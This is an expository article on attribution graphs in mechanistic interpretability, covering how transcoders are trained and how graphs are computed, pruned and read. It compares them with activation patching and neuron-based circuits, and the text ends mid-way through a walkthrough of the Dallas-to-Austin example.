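# Precomputed Attribution Graphs: How Much of a Language Model Can Be Understood Before Running Follow-Up Experiments

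## What the workflow is and what makes an investigation sequential

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output from one prompt. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside trained neural networks in understandable terms. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic gave the method its present form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. Software computes the graph once. A person or an AI agent then explores it and may run experiments on the model to check what the graph suggested. Researchers do not yet know how much of the resulting understanding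 comes from the stored graph and how much from experiments chosen after looking at it.

### Transformers, neurons and features

Language models such as Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the running vector and never overwrite it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates as

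x_mid = x + attention(x), and then x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid).

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each part of the model adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier outputs, and one can ask how much each part contributed. The model converts the last vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

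Single neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation because they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. An explanation in terms of neurons would then need many of them, each with several meanings.

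Transcoders are an attempt to get better units. A transcoder is a network that researchers train to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from the same input, using a much wider set of units of which only a few are active at once. For an input x, the activations are z = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the output is Dz + c. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

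so the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. The units are the features. Each has a row of E, which determines when it switches on, and a column of D, which determines what it writes to the stream when it does. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, that responds most to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It looks like a feature for European surnames, Polish ones above all.

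Not every feature is that clear. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder features from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model and looked for a pattern in the text that activated each one most. They judged 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not. For comparison, they mixed in 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a set of activations rather than imitating what a layer computes. They judged 38 of these interpretable, and they rated all the features without knowing which tool each came from. This is decent evidence that transcoder features are as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. It is weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct, because a pattern in the strongest examples can miss what a feature does on other text.

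Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The simpler alternative is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), trained separately for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues' CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

### The five steps

1. Researchers train a transcoder on a large body of text. This is expensive, but it happens once per model, before anyone has a particular prompt in mind.
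2. Software computes a graph for one prompt. It runs the model, records the active features and works out the direct effect of each on later features and on the output, with attention patterns held as they were.
3. Software prunes the graph, dropping the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.
4. A reader studies what remains: looks up which texts activate a feature, gives it a label, groups features with a similar role into supernodes, and follows paths from prompt to output.
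5. The reader tests the resulting story by intervention, which means changing the activation of some features in the original model and observing what follows.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals then feed features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the model itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

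The graph alone could not have settled the matter, because it describes a stand-in for the model. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model. In the best case that Ameisen and colleagues report for an 18-layer research model, it agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of the test prompts. They therefore build the graph from a local replacement model, which adds back what the transcoder misses as error nodes, so that its outputs match the original exactly on this one prompt. Even so, it may produce those outputs through different mechanisms, so both Anthropic papers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues do the same in an overview that researchers from five organisations published on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. It classes attribution graphs as "unsupervised" methods, which generate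 hypotheses, rather than "supervised" ones, which test a specific hypothesis.

### Counting rounds

In both steps 4 and 5, each finding seems to lead to the next. An investigation is more sequential the more rounds it needs, where a round is a batch of model runs that the investigator chose before seeing any of the batch's results. A thousand interventions planned in a single list count as one round, but even two interventions take two rounds if the investigator used the result of the first to choose the second.

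Theoretical computer scientists count in the same way. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) studies how to find out which variables cause which by intervening on them. A strategy gets r rounds of interventions and can use all earlier outcomes to choose each batch, so r = 1 is the non-adaptive case. The paper's example is a laboratory whose technicians can run several experiments at once but must coordinate with the scientists between batches. The paper compares the number of interventions a strategy needs with the fewest that could confirm a correct answer already in hand. In the worst case, this ratio grows as r·n^(1/r) for n variables, until r reaches log n. For 1,024 variables, ignoring constant factors, the ratio is 1,024 with one round, 64 with two and 20 with ten. Extra rounds reduce the number of experiments needed, but experiments in different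 rounds cannot run in parallel.

The counting and the trade-off between fewer runs and more waiting apply to language models, but Choo and Shiragur's theorem does not. The theorem is for cases where the direction of each causal arrow has to be discovered. In a transformer, information runs from earlier layers to later ones, so the directions are known in advance.

What makes the count easy to get wrong is that a good deal of work happens in order without adding a round.

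Computing the graph counts as one round, however long it takes. The investigator chooses the prompt and the settings, and software then works through layers and features one after another without anyone looking at an intermediate result and changing the plan. Interventions that somebody had listed before seeing the graph would belong to the same round. Training the transcoder adds no rounds because it happens before the investigation.

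Reading the stored graph is different because the order depends on what the reader finds. A reader opens a node, notices a strong input from another node and opens that one. Ameisen and colleagues designed their interface for this kind of reading. It shows details when the reader asks for them, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. But reading adds no rounds, because all the values in the graph were computed before the reader opened the first node, and a second reader who took the nodes in the opposite order would find the same values.

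An experiment adds a round when the researcher chooses it based on earlier results. For example, a researcher might suppress a feature, see something unexpected, and suppress another feature to find out why. Reading the existing results more closely could not have supplied the second result, because nobody had run the model under that condition. A graph followed by one planned batch of interventions therefore takes two rounds, and if the results of that batch prompt a new experiment, the investigation takes three.

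Dunefsky and colleagues published an unusually full account of adaptive reading. They picked a random feature in GPT-2 Small, feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder, and tried to work out what it responds to without looking at any of the text that activates it. They started from one strong activation, at a token they knew only as number 37 in example 5701, and traced the largest contributions backwards. At token 37, these came from features that respond to semicolons. At earlier positions, they found a feature for years at token 36, one for surnames at token 35 and one for an opening bracket at token 31. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations. They traced another input, which showed a similar pattern plus a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer", and only then looked at the text. Example 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

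Nearly every step in that account depended on the one before, and nearly every step was a lookup. The trace of the other input is harder to classify because it was a new computation, made after reading the first trace, so strictly speaking it started a new round. But Dunefsky and colleagues had begun by listing the inputs that activate the feature most and could have traced them all at once, which shows that an investigation can use more rounds than it needs.

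### Activation patching as the sequential comparison

Before attribution graphs, researchers normally worked in rounds of experiments. The standard experiment was activation patching. The researcher takes a prompt that produces some behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, runs the model on the first, and overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second. If the output changes, the component matters. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or more, and patching shows which attention heads and MLP layers that preference depends on. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a variant called path patching, which confines the change to one route through the model.

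Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed how several research groups had used such experiments and found that they followed a common pattern. Each group chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decided how finely to divide the model, and then carried out "an extensive and iterative series of patching experiments". Researchers typically start at the output, find the components that feed it directly, then move to the components that feed those. They then vary the dataset or the level of detail and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the explanation. Each stage depends on the results of the previous one, and a person decides what to do next.

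Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It works from the output back towards the input, removing one connection at a time and measuring how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If a removal adds less than a preset threshold to that shift, the connection stays out. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Each test runs on the connections that remain after the earlier tests, so on a strict count the number of rounds can approach the number of connections. But no step takes any judgement, which shows that a procedure can be extremely sequential and still need no investigator. This is why it matters whether somebody had to think before choosing each round. In one of their cases, the results changed with the order in which ACDC visited the connections.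 ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the behaviour, and it was sensitive to the choice of metric.

The other problem was cost. With n prompts and k components, activation patching takes on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) sets out, while a gradient approximation called attribution patching takes on the order of n. It estimates the effect of overwriting an activation e as

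(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the metric and the derivative measures how L responds to a tiny change in e. One backward pass through the model yields the derivatives for all components together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection in this way with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. All of these runs are fixed in advance, so the long chain of tests collapses into one round. Measured against circuits that people had found by hand, the shortcut did better than ACDC on two tasks out of three.

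That result is a little odd, because the estimates fit real patching poorly (R² = 0.27) on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared the two in detail. The estimates also tended to overstate the true effects by about a factor of two. Syed and colleagues point out that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, too. They advise running the fast method first and then ACDC on the connections that survive, so that experiments can correct the initial screening.

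Attribution graphs keep that division of labour. They also use derivatives from backward passes, but compute them in the local replacement model, where frozen attention patterns and transcoder features make the direct effects between features exactly linear. The arithmetic is therefore exact for the replacement model. The approximation lies in treating that model as if it worked the way the original does, and only running the original can show whether it does.

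### Why the count matters, and how far to trust it

The number of rounds affects what an automated investigator would need to be able to do. If one fixed computation captures most of what there is to learn, an AI agent can work from the resulting graph without access to the model. It has to interpret the graph well, and any number of agents can examine the same graph and compare conclusions. If much of the understanding comes only from later rounds, the agent has to plan and run experiments. It must choose which features to change and by how much, run the model, make sense of surprising results and decide when to stop, and it needs access to the model's internals at every step.

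The first arrangement is already practical for small open models. According to the overview on Neuronpedia, visitors had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site without computing infrastructure of their own. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes longer. These are their impressions of their own tool, and they apply to the cases where it works. They also say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

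Papers rarely report how many rounds an investigation took or log what the researchers did in which order, so anyone who wants the number has to reconstruct it from a text written to explain results. Some papers give partial information. Lindsey and colleagues say they chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, but did not formally preregister hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried interventions at a range of layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which could have been one batch of runs or several.

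The Dallas example takes four rounds if its steps are read in the order described, but two would have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph, then a batch of suppression experiments, then a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then swapped the California features from the second graph in for the Texas features in the original prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The two graphs do not depend on each other, and the suppressions and the swap need only the graphs, so both graphs could have been computed in the first round and all the experiments run in the second.

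## How an attribution graph is computed once for a prompt

Computing an attribution graph takes only arithmetic once someone has trained a transcoder, chosen a prompt and an output token to explain, and set the pruning thresholds.

### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues train one CLT for the whole model. At layer ℓ, an encoder E_ℓ takes the residual stream x_ℓ and computes the activations of that layer's features:

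a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones as they are, so it removes weak activations that an ordinary ReLU would let through. A decoder then estimates the output of the layer's MLP from the active features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

A PLT has only the last of these terms. In a CLT, a feature at layer 3 has one decoder vector for the MLP output of layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. For a model with L layers, the CLT therefore has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, adds a constant bias to both equations. Its printed decoder sum covers only the layers before ℓ, which is probably a mistake, since the first layer would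 then be reconstructed from the bias alone.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss compares the estimates with the true MLP outputs y_ℓ at every layer:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The sparsity loss penalises activity, where D_ℓ,i stands for all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end:

λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening a feature that is already strongly active adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features. In Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, the penalty keeps growing with the activation, which biases training toward understating how active a feature is. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, without changing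 what any feature does. Researchers choose the constants λ and c.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku is thus harder to reproduce, even with three times as many features.

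Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre AI chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. The activations for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4.

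A PLT takes less compute to train than a CLT with the same number of features. But a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance, so when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

### From the transcoder to a model that matches on one prompt

In the replacement model, attention runs as usual, but each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier estimates have altered. The CLT therefore receives inputs unlike its training data, and errors can compound from layer to layer.

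Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement for the largest 18-layer CLT only on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out what they call "boring" tokens. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many words are easy to predict, but people usually want explanations for the harder tokens.

To build the local replacement model for a prompt, software first runs the original model and records everything. It then makes three changes to the replacement model:

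- It fixes the attention patterns at their recorded values.
- It fixes the normalisation denominators. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each part reads it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.
- At every token position and layer, it adds the error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, which is whatever the CLT missed.

The exact match with the original model is not evidence that the CLT is good, because the third change guarantees it. A CLT with random features would also match exactly, but with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

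After the three changes, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold in each feature. The steps between one feature's activation and the next feature's preactivation (its value before the threshold applies) involve only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

### What an edge measures

The graph has one node for each active feature at each token position, and further nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the candidate next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, since nothing in the CLT accounts for them. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

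edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w is a weight. The weight is the amount by which the target's preactivation rises for each unit of the source's activation, counting only routes that go through no other feature.

To find the weights, software takes one target at a time. It starts from the target's encoder vector, which defines what the target responds to, and runs a backward pass through the original model. During that pass it blocks gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. The result is a vector for every earlier layer and position that describes how sensitive the target is to a change there. Multiplying this vector by what the source writes gives the weight. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the weight is a sum over the layers ℓ from the source's own up to the one before the target's:

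w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_s,ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J_ℓ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives from the backward pass. With the nonlinear parts blocked, J_ℓ is a sum over routes. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or moves to another position through an attention head, which scales the route's contribution by how strongly the head attended to that source position on this prompt. The graph does not show why the head attended there.

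One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features. At 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 1,760 active features and needs about as many backward passes.

Part of each weight is the same on every prompt. When a source and target are connected through the residual stream at the same position, that part depends only on the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. Researchers can calculate these "virtual weights" for an entire CLT without choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the strongest virtual weights of a feature for naming games, and many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between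 them. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this interference because it includes only active features.

### An example with three features

Suppose features A and B feed feature C, and A and C feed the output. The table shows the activations, weights and edges. Its last column gives each edge as a share of all edges into the same target, using absolute values.

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value | Share of the target's input |
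| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A → C | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B → C | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| C → output | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| A → output | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

C's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges, 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. If that is above C's threshold, JumpReLU leaves it unchanged, so C's activation is also 0.9. The output receives 2.7 + 0.3 = 3.0.

The edges account exactly for what happened on this prompt, but they are less reliable for predicting the effect of a change. A contributes 0.3 to the output directly and 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6 through C, so subtracting both contributions would lower the output by 3.9, to −0.9. If A were actually removed, C's preactivation would fall to −0.3, C would switch off, and the output would be 0. This discrepancy comes from C's threshold, so it occurs within the replacement model regardless of how closely that model resembles the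 original.

### Influence

A direct edge leaves out everything a feature does through other features. To include indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence matrix. They replace all edges with their absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1, which gives the shares in the last column of the table. Call the matrix of these shares M, with a row for each target and a column for each source. M holds routes of one step, M² holds routes of two steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives

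influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side gives the whole sum from one matrix inversion. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, software averages a node's influence over them, weighted by their probabilities.

In the example, A reaches the output directly with a strength of 0.1 and through C with a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so its influence is 0.82. B reaches the output only through C, so its influence is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The two influences add up to 1 because everything that feeds into the output ultimately comes from A and B.

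Influence ignores the signs of edges. B's influence of 0.18 therefore doesn't show that B lowers the output. Without B, C's activation would be 1.2 and the output would be 3.9 instead of 3.0. A feature with two strong routes of opposite sign could even have high influence and no net effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before rescaling. In the example, this would give A an influence of 1 and B an influence of 0, which would hide B's role. The stored edges keep their signs, so a reader can still see from the edge from B to C that B suppresses C.

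### Pruning and the two scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software prunes it in two steps. It first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of about 98%. These default thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

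In the three-feature example, the default would keep C and A and drop B, because C and A account for 1.72 of the 1.90 units of influence. The pruned graph would not show that anything had been inhibiting C.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to more influential nodes. If B in the example were an error node and A traced back entirely to the prompt, the replacement score would be 0.82. Completeness would be higher, because only C would receive input from an error node, and that error would supply only a fifth of C's input.

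When software scores a pruned graph, it counts the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues show how different pruning thresholds affect the graph for one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness by 17 points but leaves few enough nodes for a person to study. Removing another 28 nodes lowers completeness by a further 12 points.

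The scores can also be used to compare CLTs with PLTs. On the one example prompt for which Ameisen and colleagues print both scores, the CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the PLT graph has 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths in PLT graphs help explain the larger gap in replacement scores, because losses multiply along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, 64% of the influence traces back to the prompt after two steps, but only 41% after four. The CLT also did better on average across many prompts, but the size of the gap on this one prompt may not be typical.

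Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the prompts differ from Ameisen and colleagues', so the higher scores do not show that the CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Researchers therefore still train on reconstruction error and hope that reducing it also improves the graphs.

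### What people decide before seeing the graph

Some of the advance decisions are easy to revise after seeing the graph and others are not.

| Decision | What changing it takes | Does it add a round? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | Computing every feature and edge again, perhaps after new training | Yes |
| Prompt | Computing a new graph | Yes |
| Output token to explain | One more backward pass from the new token; the edges between features stay the same | Yes |
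| Pruning thresholds | Arithmetic on the stored edges | No |

The last row assumes that somebody kept the unpruned graph. If so, a reader who suspects that pruning removed something like feature B can reduce the loss by raising the threshold, without access to the model. But if the transcoder has no feature for the relevant concept, the reader cannot fix that from the stored graph.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save computation by computing only part of the graph, which is especially useful for long prompts. The software first computes the edges into the output and estimates the influence of every node it has found. It then computes the edges into the most influential unexplored nodes, updates the estimates, and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. It treats nodes as errors until it explores them. In the three-feature example, the first pass finds C with an influence of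 0.9 and A with 0.1, so the software explores C first. That raises A's influence to 0.82 and adds B at 0.18, so it explores A next.

This variant is sequential, since each backward pass depends on the results of earlier ones. A fixed rule determines every choice, so nobody has to interpret a feature or form a hypothesis along the way. ACDC is similar in that respect, but the order of its tests can change its results, whereas an edge in an attribution graph has the same value whenever it is computed. Working in order saves computation and adds no edges that are missing from the full graph. But it can select a slightly worse set of nodes, because a node whose influence runs through many weak routes seems unimportant until the software has explored those routes.

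### Could the graph use neurons instead?

Training the transcoder takes more compute than any other step, and using one introduces error nodes. Using the model's own neurons instead would avoid both problems, because they need no extra training and reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. Ameisen and colleagues accept that one could apply the rest of their method to neurons and still learn useful things. But in their comparison, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. For that comparison, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, because they had found strong activations easier to interpret than weak ones.

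In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that this was the wrong comparison, because Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, which can differ greatly from how much they affect the output. Arora and colleagues instead select neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For example, "The parents" calls for "are", not "is". Each neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence, multiplied by a gradient that measures how much the neuron affects the model's preference for the right verb form. Attention patterns and normalisation denominators were frozen, as in an attribution graph, and so was part of the nonlinearity inside each neuron. One backward pass scored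 every neuron.

One experiment scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the best ones on 40 new pairs. It replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and averaging out those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

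Part of the improvement came from changing what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which are added to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the last matrix mixes them, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also used their method to repeat the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups (Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin"), much like the supernodes that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude with a CLT. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except states. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron in layer 23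 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

This is good evidence that one can trace a circuit without training a dictionary, but weaker evidence that the result is as easy to understand as a CLT graph. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with CLTs. They picked the 23 neurons in the Dallas example by hand from 257 (9%), having already excluded 12 others by hand. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The method still requires preparation. Its neuron descriptions came from an earlier project in which language models proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron and a scoring procedure kept the best.

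Edges between neurons also mean something slightly different from edges between transcoder features. A transcoder feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges because the transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinearity. With neurons, the software has to pass credit through that nonlinearity. Where a neuron multiplies two quantities, Arora and colleagues halve the gradient so that the contributions add up to the right total. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but a different one would give different edges.

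### The claim that most neurons are readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay arguing that the case against neurons rested on a misreading. Cammarata, who had helped develop the superposition explanation, now thinks neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts mainly because researchers have not looked hard enough for what the concepts have in common. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects V-shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann.

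The essay's main estimate for language models, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the remaining mixture "recursive generalization", meaning that a neuron develops related functions during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

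Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. As thezvi points out, the two figures are not comparable, because the older one is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times gives a new figure for GPT-2 XL of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise, but a change in what counts as understanding a neuron could explain some of it.

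Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made that objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that knowing what a neuron mostly does can ever guarantee a complete understanding, since it might do something quite different in combination with others. Some commentators at OpenAI called it a historic moment. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful commentary, still warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

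Nanda's objection matters especially for attribution graphs, because an edge reflects what a neuron did on one prompt, which may not be its main function. If the neuron in Cammarata's example is labelled "iy" and the prompt contains "do it yourself", a reader of the graph will misunderstand that step, even though an audit would count the neuron as understood. Transcoder features can also have misleading labels, so this problem does not decisively favour them. Even if neurons were readable, a circuit of 257 of them would still be long. Researchers would have to trace the same prompts in the same model with both kinds of unit to find out whether the transcoder is worth using, comparing how many nodes each needs and how often its labels hold up under intervention. Arora and colleagues call for part of this test when they say that every new dictionary method should be compared against neurons.

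## How people read a stored graph

Even a pruned graph is mostly numbers. A reader views it in a browser and has to work out what the features mean, which of them belong together, and which routes from the prompt to the output matter.

### What the reader sees

An open-source library called circuit-tracer includes the interface that Ameisen and colleagues designed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a screen with four panes:

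- the pruned graph, with a control for filtering it further;
- for whichever node the reader clicks on, the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes most to;
- a page about the selected feature, with a space for the reader's label;
- the nodes that the reader has pinned, with the edges between them.

The feature page is the main evidence for what a feature means. It shows passages that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens highlighted. Ameisen and colleagues include passages that activate it only weakly, which helps because a feature can seem to have one clear meaning when strongly active but respond to other things when weakly active. The page also lists the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses through its direct effect on the output. These lists are usually more informative for features in later layers. Researchers prepare the pages in advance by running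 the model over a large collection of text.

### Input, output and middle features

Input features are among the easiest to label. They respond to a particular token or a group of closely related tokens, and most are in early layers. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A reader can see from the highlighted text that three features in that graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts.

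Output features promote a particular next token, or a group of related ones, and most are in late layers. Researchers label them "say X". The highlighted token can be misleading because the label should describe the token after it. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature in Gemma 2 2B that an automatic labeller had described as "citation numbers". In all the sampled passages, the token right after the strongest activation was "8", so "say 8" is a better label. The list of promoted tokens didn't help because it had nothing to do with the number 8.

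Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. A feature for Texas can be active on the word "Dallas" in a sentence that never mentions Texas. The reader may need to consider the passages that activate the feature, the tokens it promotes and the features it is connected to. The label then depends partly on how the reader has labelled the connected features, so one mistake can lead to another. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also found that even imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure.

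The words a feature is active on in the prompt can also mislead a reader. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) describe a feature that is active on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, with a strength of 3.6. A reader could easily mistake it for a feature that detects "is". When they ran the model on five related prompts, the feature was also active on "as" and "the", and it reached 63 on the "the" just before "capital city". They concluded that it promotes the word "capital". A reader might have reached the same conclusion from the feature page, but only if the stored passages showed the pattern.

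### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" makes a good exercise because the model could plausibly reach "Austin" in two ways. It could identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could go straight from Dallas to Austin after training on enough similar sentences.

People who trace circuits often work backwards from the output, as Patel, Zhang and Hu note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, that reading would go roughly like this:

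1. The reader opens the output node for "Austin" and looks at its strongest inputs. Some are features that promote the token "Austin", so the reader labels them "say Austin" and groups them.
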